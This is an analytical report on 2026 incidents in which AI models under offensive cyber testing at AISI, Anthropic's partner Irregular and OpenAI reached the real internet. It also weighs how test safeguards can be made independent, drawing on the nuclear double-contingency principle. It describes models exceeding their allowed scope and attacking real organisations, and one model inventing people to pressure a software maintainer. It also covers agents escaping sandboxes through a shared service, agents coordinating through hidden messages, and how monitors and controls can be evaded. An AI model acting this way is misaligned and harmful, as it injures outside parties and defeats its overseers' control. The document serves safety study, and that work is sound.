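A virtual machine kept the models away from AISI's own systems. That barrier held, and no model tried to break through it, but it did not protect anyone else. Outsiders depended on the models choosing to stay inside the simulated networks. OpenAI's (2026) account of the runs with GPT-5.6 Sol says that the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems out of scope. The prompt gave no rules for using the internet. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI's technical report lists this omission among five possible contributing factors. UK AISI says it had not been clear that models with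 alignment training needed such instructions.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The software developer Willison (2026) describes a timeline from the technical report, which covers more than 34 hours.

Some prompts contained an error that made the challenge appear to have no permitted solution. This may have led the models to try other routes, but models also left the test in runs where the instructions were correct. In its discussion of the AISI runs, *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes the institute's view that the errors "do not fully explain the behaviors".

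AISI discovered the unsanctioned activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff began investigating within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. The activity had been going on since 25 July, and nobody had built a monitor to watch the test itself.

People outside AISI did more to prevent harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was wary of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

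An accident in this test needed only one change, a model aiming at a real target. That happened in about one run in twelve, so under DOE's rule it was part of normal operation, and the test had no contingencies. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters.

AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. The network settings changed little as the models became more capable, and by its own account AISI did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Bowen warned of the same problem in nuclear plants.

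The runs affected each other, which makes the figure of one in twelve less reliable. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's model had left in public. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, most of them from one sustained effort.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later tested how strong the models' restraint was by restarting the most serious run in a simulation, just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked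 in 3 of 25 samples.

With 25 samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. Testers would also normally put such an instruction in the prompt, not in a summary. But even 3 per cent is far too high for a control that has to work across hundreds of runs. The problem was not limited to Mythos 5, since six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

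### Anthropic and Irregular: an environment that was not sealed

Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. By 24 July it had found three incidents involving six runs, the earliest from April. All three happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers.

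The filters and usual monitoring were deliberately turned off, though the models kept their safety training. Protection for the outside world depended on the environment having no internet connection, but it had one because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with its partner. The statement in the prompt that there was no internet access could not block a connection. The prompt also did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

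Irregular's engineers also normally check that no real company uses a name they have invented, according to *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In one scenario they missed a little-known website with the same name as the fictional target. This would have been harmless in a sealed environment, but the connection was open, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. A better name check would not have made up for the open connection, since at least two of the other incidents did not involve a shared name.

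The consequences varied:

- Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic's later assessment adds that it deleted records.
- Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped after concluding that it was real.

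The registry's automatic checks removed the malicious software after about an hour. The tests ran on separate infrastructure, so they had no access to Anthropic's internal systems or customer data. Anthropic describes no control that interrupted the four Opus 4.7 runs. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

The first review, which relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, also missed an incident. In August, while collecting material for the independent evaluation group METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that the search had overlooked. Anthropic reports that one of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million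 that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, and it brought the total to seven runs.

If the same fault lay behind all four incidents, it went unnoticed for about six months. One reason, according to Irregular, is that the logs of a hacking test are full of activity that looks like an attack, so ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what the model is supposed to do. The real intrusions occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

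In principle, an accident in these tests required two changes: the test environment had to be unsealed, and the model had to act on a real system. But in each affected run the environment was unsealed from the start, so only the model could prevent an accident. The first review found six such runs, about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Earlier in the year the company had done a great deal to harden its own systems, but that work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. For most of them, Anthropic only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

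The same fault affected OpenAI. The company said Irregular told it on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website in the same way. So one partner's mistake had removed the same barrier for more than one developer.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. A harness is the software that runs a test. The models had been told they had no internet access, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to believe they were in a simulation.

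Anthropic has since revised this view and now believes that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also regrets drawing strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements about them.

The change rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued on most of the other paths that the researchers generated from the same run.

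This affects how many controls the tests had. Going by the July account, the models' restraint might have been a sound second control that a false prompt had disabled. Later evidence suggests that this restraint was already weak, at least in Mythos 5. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved in similar ways about 30 per cent of the time, which is better but still far from unlikely. Anthropic is unsure how well its simulations predict real-world behaviour.

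Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a prompt with clear limits might have prevented some of its intrusions. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### OpenAI: several barriers and one shared service

OpenAI's incident began during tests on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) states that both had reduced refusals for the test and ran without the filters used in its public products.

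The tests also lacked the standard instructions given to OpenAI's public models and a system in which a second model reviews risky actions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on most of its internal coding work but had not extended them to these tests. Unlike a filter, a monitor that only alerts staff need not change the score, so leaving it out had little benefit for the test.

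OpenAI had more barriers than either of the other testers. Each agent, a running copy of a model, worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. Network controls blocked outgoing connections, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. They could install software only through a shared package service, which fetched it from the internet.

The package service had a legitimate connection across the boundary, and many runs used it at once. From 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. They also used the service to leave each other messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.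 As METR understands it, the package service was not designed to keep its users apart, so the separation between agents was partly an assumption.

The sandbox failed, but agents could reach the internet without that failure. On 9 July the network controls correctly blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent got out through the shared service instead. That agent and another had each taken control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. But OpenAI dates the first internet access in this incident to 8 July, the day before.

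At OpenAI, isolation from the internet and separation between agents both depended on the shared service. This resembles the imaginary tank whose volume and concentration limits came from the same laboratory sample. A faulty sample would be an accident, though, while the agents were looking for a weakness.

Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications it hosts. The agents also used four accounts on four other services and entered OpenAI's own systems, where they had administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

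Hugging Face did most to limit the damage. Its monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff closed the entry point and rebuilt the affected machines. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, report that Hugging Face had contained the attack before OpenAI contacted the company about its models' involvement.

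Staff had seen earlier warning signs, but the alert that led OpenAI to the cause came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents regained internet access. The alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, and investigators didn't connect it with Hugging Face until the next day. OpenAI then stopped the tests and cut the research environment off from the shared service.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that running a model with the instructions and surrounding software used in its public products could make the model over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. In its technical report, OpenAI now calls for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" for each security objective. This is close to the double contingency principle, which the report does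 not mention.

### How well the three labels fit

The tests with more barriers did not have less harm, but this is weak evidence against barriers because the tests were so different. AISI had no barriers between its models and the internet, and it found no real harm. OpenAI had the most barriers and suffered the widest intrusion. AISI ran 122 attempts and noticed the problem within about three days, while METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of them copies of an unusually persistent model.

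Many of the models were also stuck, a shared weakness of the tests that the count of barriers leaves out. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. METR adds that some tasks were unintentionally impossible. At AISI, the faulty prompts made the challenge look impossible. Two of Anthropic's incidents began when a model had trouble reaching its fictional target. An unsolvable task gives a model more reason to test the boundary, so the controls face more challenges, however many controls there are.

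AISI's label is the best supported, because the institute explicitly says that it allowed internet access and that no model escaped its sandbox. Less is known about how often similar incidents had happened before. In August AISI was still auditing its past evaluations, and in November Järviniemi and colleagues were still sharing transcripts with METR for an independent review.

Anthropic's tests may not have had even one barrier. Neither company has published how the environment was meant to be sealed, or whether anyone sealed it. If Irregular's engineers thought the test was supposed to have internet access, the barrier existed only in Anthropic's plans. Irregular calls the access unintentional, but also argues that realistic tests sometimes need it. It traces the problem to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. CyberScoop's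 *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* points out that Irregular gave few details of what it had fixed.

The number of runs with an open connection is also missing. The 141,006 runs were those in which a model could have obtained access, and Irregular's figure of fewer than one in 10,000 covers its advanced simulations in general. Neither figure shows how often the models' restraint failed when a connection was open. If only a few hundred runs had a working connection, it failed far more often than the published figures suggest.

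OpenAI's label depends mainly on its own description of its controls. The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at the company and focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. They did not check OpenAI's technical report, and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure was outside the scope of their investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

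A strict reviewer might credit OpenAI with only one effective barrier if a flaw in the shared service was enough to let an agent out. Anthropic's boundary was also supposed to have one barrier, but OpenAI's was actually in place, and OpenAI's models had to find an unknown flaw to get past it.

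## Can the safeguards on an AI test fail together?

OpenAI had several barriers around its tests, but its models got out through one shared service, which a nuclear engineer would call a common cause. A capable model may search for a common cause, which nothing in a uranium plant does, and this is the strongest objection to using the double contingency principle for AI tests.

The principle depends on two failures being independent. For a uranium tank with a detector and a drain, engineers can estimate how often each safeguard fails, and the uranium cannot learn to block the drain. A sandbox has no such fixed failure rate, because how often it fails depends on which model is inside, how long the model works and whether it is stuck on its task.

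### A hazard that searches

Models in cyber tests often look for routes the tester did not intend. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Three months earlier, it described a sandboxed agent that identified the institute by name despite countermeasures and inferred who its human operator was.

More time gives a model more chances to find a weakness. OpenAI found that the longer its models could work on a task, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox. Staff rebuilt the package service on 5 and 6 July and closed the routes they knew about, but by 8 July agents had found another. A repaired valve may also leak again, but the liquid doesn't search for other ways out as these agents did.

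Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, disagrees with this picture. He argues that faulty test environments caused the recent failures, that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them, and that the models did not outsmart their keepers. This fairly describes the Anthropic incidents, where Anthropic says the models "had no need to 'hack out' of anything". It fits OpenAI's case less well, because the agents there exploited previously unknown flaws. Irregular takes a middle position, believing that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents like its own, but that this may not hold for stronger models.

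Even an ordinary mistake in a safeguard is more dangerous when a model is searching for one. A plant can run for years with a flaw that no batch happens to expose, but in an AI test it is safer to assume that the model will find any flaw that exists.

### Shared equipment and credentials

Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package service. This credential let agents in separate sandboxes start leaving each other messages there without exploiting a software flaw, so the sandboxes were not independent.

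The same service was also used in training, where OpenAI's research model learned to reach the internet through it. The company found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. A flaw in one service therefore weakened two protections, the network boundary and the model's tendency not to bypass it. A reviewer who inspected only the July tests could have missed the connection, because some of the damage to the second protection happened earlier, in training.

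Developers can also share a supplier. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. If two developers use the same supplier, a clean record at one is little evidence of the quality of the other's own checks.

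Time pressure is another possible shared cause. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models. The same deadline could rush the engineer setting up the network, the colleague checking company names and whoever reads the logs, although Irregular does not blame its mistakes on haste.

### A shared false belief about the test

In the tests that Anthropic reported in July, staff and models both wrongly assumed there was no internet connection. Staff therefore had less reason to watch for outside traffic, and the models had reason to think their targets were simulated. The belief that the vessels at Y-12 held only water had a similar effect on the people checking them.

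Software that monitors a model can make the same mistake as the model. In September 2026, Anthropic found that one offline monitor would have accepted a model's mistaken account of its surroundings. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour.

None of these monitors was running during the incidents. Anthropic built the blocking monitors afterwards to catch sandbox escapes, so their success on these cases is less impressive than success on an unfamiliar incident would be. The offline monitor's failure is more informative. If a monitor relies on the same false premise as the model, a tester who counts the model's restraint and the monitor as two controls may find that both fail together.

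### A more capable model weakens every software barrier

A new model that is better at finding flaws can weaken every software barrier around a test at once, without anyone changing them. This can happen even when different teams wrote the barriers and the barriers run on different machines with different credentials.

Suppose an ordinary model gets past each of two barriers in one run out of 1,000, and a strong model gets past each in one run out of 10. For either model, the two barriers fail independently. The tester thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the new model is strong.

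Averaged over the two possibilities, each barrier fails in about one run in 92. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of one run in 8,400. The correct figure is about one in 1,000, because nearly all the double failures occur when the model is strong. The tester has underestimated the risk by a factor of eight, even though the barriers share no defect.

UK AISI had this problem with a judgment rather than a calculation. It was too slow to revisit its earlier decision that open internet access was an acceptable risk.

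The institute's own measurements show how quickly such a decision can go out of date. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models beat that trend. Over a year, tasks would become 2.8 times as long at the slower rate and 5.9 times as long at the faster one. Task length does not measure how often a sandbox will fail, but a yearly review would clearly be too slow.

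Models also differ in how readily they cross a boundary. Anthropic gave eight of its models two kinds of simulated test. One was a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. The other used ordinary coding tasks that the model could not finish without probing or breaking its sandbox.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
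|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 would look very safe from the coding results alone, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises. Anthropic warns that the rates in these exercises are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

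Newer models can behave worse than older ones. AISI found that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than the company's earlier models. Markovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* that the targets were outside the scope of the exercise. Whether such behavior is "unlikely" therefore has to be judged again for each model and each kind of test, and a rate measured on an older model or a different task is only a starting point.

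Better models can also help defenders. AISI has used frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations, and OpenAI expects such automated checks to improve as models do. This offsets part of the problem, as long as the checking model is about as capable as the one under test and staff fix what it finds before the test begins.

### Do alignment methods fail together?

Alignment methods are ways of getting a model to behave as its developers intend. In the preprint *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether combining several of these methods provides several layers of protection. They start with an example in which ten methods each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together one time in ten billion. If the methods always fail on the same occasions, they all fail together one time in ten,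 so using ten gives no more protection than using one.

Dung and Mai then compare seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into the way developers already train models:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses ratings from another model.
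- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

Five of the seven conditions threaten all three methods. They may fail if models become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps, if a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, or if training on one narrow bad habit spreads into general misbehaviour. They may also fail if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, or if good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. The sixth condition, collusion between AI systems, threatens the two methods that use more than one model. The seventh, the cost of safety, is not a serious obstacle for any of the three.

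Less similar methods share fewer ways of failing. In AI debate, two models argue in front of a judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending to behave well. Representation engineering changes the internal activity linked to traits such as honesty, and may cope better than debate with collusion or with narrow bad habits that spread to other behaviour. Dung and Mai think the two methods would cover most of each other's weaknesses, if developers can make them work together. Both could still fail if good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

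Foom, a science journalism site, concludes from the preprint that AI companies' safety techniques do not meet the standard of defence in depth, which requires several independent protections. Foom traces this standard to fields such as nuclear engineering. Its conclusion goes further than the preprint, in which Dung and Mai compare methods on paper and do not audit any company. They also leave out monitoring and other controls around the model, though they consider these promising additions.

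Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Two techniques can share a failure mode and still fail on different occasions, so shared failure modes suggest that failures may be correlated but do not measure the correlation. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more optimistic about layering safeguards. It finds that combining them across training, deployment and later monitoring strengthens overall protection. The two views are compatible, since a training method and a network barrier share fewer causes of failure than two training methods do.

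The preprint gives a good reason not to count each training method as a separate control in an AI test. Evidence from 2026 also supports this. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models from several providers attacked on invalid grounds in simulations, so choosing another company's model would not necessarily avoid the problem. More training of a similar kind can still improve the existing control, though it does not add a second one. Anthropic compared the final Mythos 5 with a version that had the same early training but more alignment training afterwards. On a scale of biased reasoning where 1 is best, the final model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8.

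### Must a model defeat every control at once?

OpenAI's technical report says that when an organisation has several independent controls, a group of agents must "simultaneously circumvent the full suite", but "simultaneously" is too strong.

Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of defeating each of two controls on any attempt. If it must defeat both on the same attempt, it needs a million attempts on average. If the first control stays defeated while the model works on the second, it needs about 2,000, so the second control only doubles the number of attempts.

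The agents in OpenAI's tests could keep the progress they made. The same report warns that such systems can "share discoveries" and "build on one another's progress", and the agents could do both through the message board. Defeating one control may also make the next one easier to defeat, for example by exposing a credential.

OpenAI's claim becomes much stronger if staff notice the first failure and restore that control before the second control fails. The word "concurrent" in the nuclear rule expresses the same idea. OpenAI asks for independent controls for detection as well as prevention, and detection stops an attacker from defeating the barriers one by one. OpenAI adds that models may attack the controls themselves, so the detector needs protection too.

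The July incident gives the claim some support, because OpenAI's network controls still blocked an agent that had already taken over the machine hosting its sandbox. The agent got out through the shared service instead.

### Does safety training count as a control?

A more capable model is not necessarily less restrained, so safety training might avoid the problem of growing ability. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable of the models Anthropic compared and the least likely to try to leave its sandbox. Anthropic wants its models to behave well even when every other safeguard has failed.

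Under the double contingency principle, a control must be unlikely to fail, and most of the failure rates in the table are far too high to meet that requirement. A safeguard that fails three times in ten is worth having because it cuts the number of accidents by about two thirds, but it fails too often to count as a second control.

Testers also have trouble noticing when this safeguard has weakened. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain alignment exercises, partly because employees found it much more usable. The company's evaluations showed only a small difference between the two, within the variation it had seen before. It now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. The NRC gives no credit for a second wall if nobody would notice a leak in the first, and a similar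 objection applies here.

How restrained the model remains depends on which safeguards the tester has removed. The judgments in this table come from applying the nuclear criteria, which no developer appears to have adopted as a rule.

| Unrestricted model | Restraint that remains | Count it as a control? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters off, safety training intact | Possibly substantial, but it varies by model and task | No, unless realistic tests show that failure is unlikely |
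| Refusals reduced | Uncertain | No |
| Helpful-only model | No trained refusals, though it may follow limits in the prompt | No |
| Early or research version | May lack the safety training of a released model | No |

A helpful-only model might follow a limit written in its prompt, because following instructions is part of being helpful. But such a limit is an administrative control, and GPT-6 Astra's behaviour shows that a model can disregard administrative controls.

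The case for counting a model's restraint as a safeguard is strongest when its safety training is intact. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this restraint fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Those runs would have to be realistic, which is hard to arrange safely. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they said, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody can be sure how they would have acted in a real one.

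AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Developers can keep improving safety training, while testers do not count it as one of the safeguards.

### Barriers that depend less on the model's skill

A model's ability does not weaken every barrier equally, which is the best reply to the adaptive-hazard objection. A firewall is software that a model can study and may defeat. Having no network connection at all, the closest equivalent in an AI test to a narrow tank, leaves a model much less to work on, however capable it is.

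There must be no connection at all, though, including through indirect routes such as OpenAI's package service, and many tests need some kind of link. Anthropic's default for cyber evaluations permits one outside connection, to the interface through which the environment reaches the model. One narrow link is much easier to protect than a general-purpose network, but protecting it still depends on software.

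People can also make mistakes about a connection that should not exist, as they did in Anthropic's tests. But a misunderstanding between two companies does not become more likely when the next model is better at hacking. The failure rate depends mainly on how people set up and check the environment, so experience from earlier tests remains useful when the model changes, and this barrier and a monitor would usually fail for different reasons.

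Some tests need internet access to be realistic, and this reply doesn't apply to them. In those tests, every barrier between the model and a stranger's computer is either software or the model's own restraint, so the objection still mostly holds.

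## What would two independent controls look like for an offensive test?

An offensive cyber test would meet the double contingency principle if an attack could reach a real system only after two unlikely, independent failures. This requires two controls between the model and the outside world, each of which still works if the other fails.

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, AISI and the Australian government each published controls for offensive tests. None appears to have had the double contingency principle in mind, so judging whether their controls would count as two independent controls means applying NRC's and DOE's criteria to them.

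### Four sets of published practice

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the July disclosures, and briefly paused its own. During the pause it built a blocking monitor that looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. The monitor stops a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows itself:

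- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model under test first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox, by studying its configuration and then by trying to escape under close human supervision.
- The partner confirms that the task can be solved.
- The prompt sets out what is in and out of scope. It gives an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of making a claim ("You do not have internet access").
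- A monitor that has been given the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

The last item is a weaker requirement than the one Anthropic sets for itself. Anthropic's monitor blocks an action in advance, but a partner could comply with a monitor that ends the exercise after the first out-of-scope action, which might already have harmed someone.

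OpenAI's plan is based on the assumption that a model may take over any single machine or service. High-risk code has to run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the wider computing cluster. The code has no direct or indirect route to the internet. At most, it can use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing shared services that could provide a way around these barriers.

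OpenAI uses monitors that read the models' reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity becoming apparent. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI was still building the tools to halt every run of a chosen evaluation at once.

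In August, AISI promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a rethink of how it designs evaluations. In October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that AISI had made all three changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations. AISI calls this the first phase of the work.

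Eleven days later, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) for the rest of the industry. It sets out the practices and controls that AISI considers most urgent, arguing that AI progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes it as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models. The proposals are voluntary, but AISI hopes the resulting best practice could later inform formal technical standards, which is roughly how the double contingency principle began.

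The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), is the only one of the four written for any organisation that runs such tests. It covers higher-risk testing, including tests with a model's own safeguards reduced or disabled. Its key actions include working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, giving the agent few permissions, and using short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. Organisations should also test their emergency shutdown procedures.

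### How the controls compare

The table sorts the main controls by the questions a criticality reviewer would ask. The classifications are interpretations, and the last column in particular depends on the details of each test.

| Control | Kind | What would defeat it | What it shares with other controls | When staff would notice a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox without internet, checked before each evaluation (Anthropic) | Engineered, with a check that may be administrative | A wrong setting that the check misses, or an unknown flaw | Possibly the staff who run the monitor | At the next check, or when the monitor sees a connection |
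| Blocking monitor (Anthropic) | Engineered | An attack that looks as if it is in scope | The written scope | Perhaps only in a later review |
| Scope stated in the prompt (Anthropic) | Administrative | A model that disregards it, or an error in the text | The written scope | When the monitor flags an action |
| Two layers of network isolation (OpenAI) | Engineered | A route through a service that both layers permit | Permitted services | When a network alert goes off |
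| Reasoning monitor with staff on call (OpenAI) | Engineered alert, administrative response | Activity the monitor misses, or a slow response | Staff who also handle other alerts | Perhaps only in a later review |
| Fine-grained network controls (AISI) | Engineered | Harmful use of a permitted site | The decision about what the test may reach | When live monitoring flags the traffic |
| Live monitoring (AISI) | Engineered if it blocks, partly administrative if it only flags | An attack that looks as if it is in scope | The decision about what the test may reach | Perhaps only in a later review |
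| Limited, short-lived credentials (*Securing AI testing environments*) | Engineered | Credentials that the model finds elsewhere | Little, if separate staff manage them | When someone sees unexpected access |
| Emergency shutdown (*Securing AI testing environments*) | Administrative | Nobody realising that it is needed | The monitor that gives the warning | At the next drill |

Most of the controls are at least partly engineered, the kind that nuclear standards prefer. But a monitor that misses an attack raises no alert, so its failure can go unnoticed, like a leak between the walls of a double-walled vessel. Regular tests with known bad behaviour could reveal a weak monitor, and OpenAI plans to use automated probes to check that its controls are working.

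A control that only warns people also acts more slowly than one that blocks. Under OpenAI's targets, up to an hour could pass between the monitor detecting a problem and staff pausing the run. Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 real systems in about that time. Alerts are valuable because they reduce how long a fault lasts, but they don't block the first harmful action.

### A sealed test

The most promising pair of controls for a sealed test is a verified lack of internet access and a separately run monitor that blocks attacks. An attack could then reach a real system only if there were an open route that nobody had found and the monitor also failed to block the attack.

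Showing that an open route is unlikely is harder. Besides the four incidents in Irregular's environments, Anthropic's search of its own recent evaluations found sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. After its July incident, OpenAI had another lapse on 20 September, when one of its frontier models used a misconfiguration to reach the internet during training. OpenAI paused the work until the end of the month.

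A strict reviewer would therefore give no credit for the seal alone. NRC wants a plant to identify whatever makes an event unlikely, and for an open route that might be the check before each evaluation. Nobody had made an effective check before the incidents Anthropic reported in July. Neither company knew the environment was open until Anthropic's additional monitoring found it, and Anthropic says that carefully validating every access path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

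A reliable check before every evaluation would also limit a fault to a single evaluation. The fault in Irregular's environments may have gone unnoticed for about six months. The check wouldn't catch a route out that opens later, such as the one the agents at OpenAI made after the tests had started.

Having the model attack its own sandbox is a good way to look for such routes, because the searcher is as capable as the model being contained. A short search by one agent is still much weaker than a real attack. OpenAI's incident involved about 1,200 communicating agents, and Anthropic therefore wants partners to test at length. The search is itself a dangerous capability experiment. Anthropic says it should take place without internet access and "ideally" inside a second sandbox. The double contingency principle would require a second barrier, since the model is instructed to defeat the first.

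The monitor's value depends heavily on what happens after it raises an alert. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 runs, the check has missed an open route, and the model tries that route once in every run. Suppose also that the monitor misses one attempt in 100. If each alert ends only the run that caused it, about ten attempts get through, and the second control has barely helped. If the runs take place one after another and the first alert stops them all, the chance of any attempt getting through is about 1 per cent. Anthropic's monitor ends the task and alerts a person, so whether the other runs stop depends on that person.

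The two controls must also fail for different reasons. Anthropic asks its partners to run their own monitors, so the same company, and perhaps the same engineer, may set up both the network and the monitor. The NRC generally doesn't accept related actions by one person as independent. A "separately run" monitor would need different people and, as far as possible, different machines and credentials, but Anthropic doesn't require this of its partners.

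The written scope is another possible shared cause of failure. Under Anthropic's practices, the tester puts the scope in the prompt and also gives it to the monitor. In the Irregular scenario whose fictional target shared a real company's name, a scope document containing that name could have made the company look like a legitimate target to both the model and the monitor. As with the bad laboratory sample, one error would have undermined two limits. A monitor that reacts to any traffic leaving the sandbox avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on identifying who owns the target system. Anthropic's monitor checks for unexpected internet access, which makes it a better second control alongside the seal than a monitor that only compares actions with the scope.

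The pair could therefore qualify, but the published evidence doesn't yet show that it does. None of the developers has published how often its monitor misses an attack. Neither Anthropic's practices nor OpenAI's plan says that a run must stop if its monitor stops working, whereas a critical assembly must shut down when a safety device loses power.

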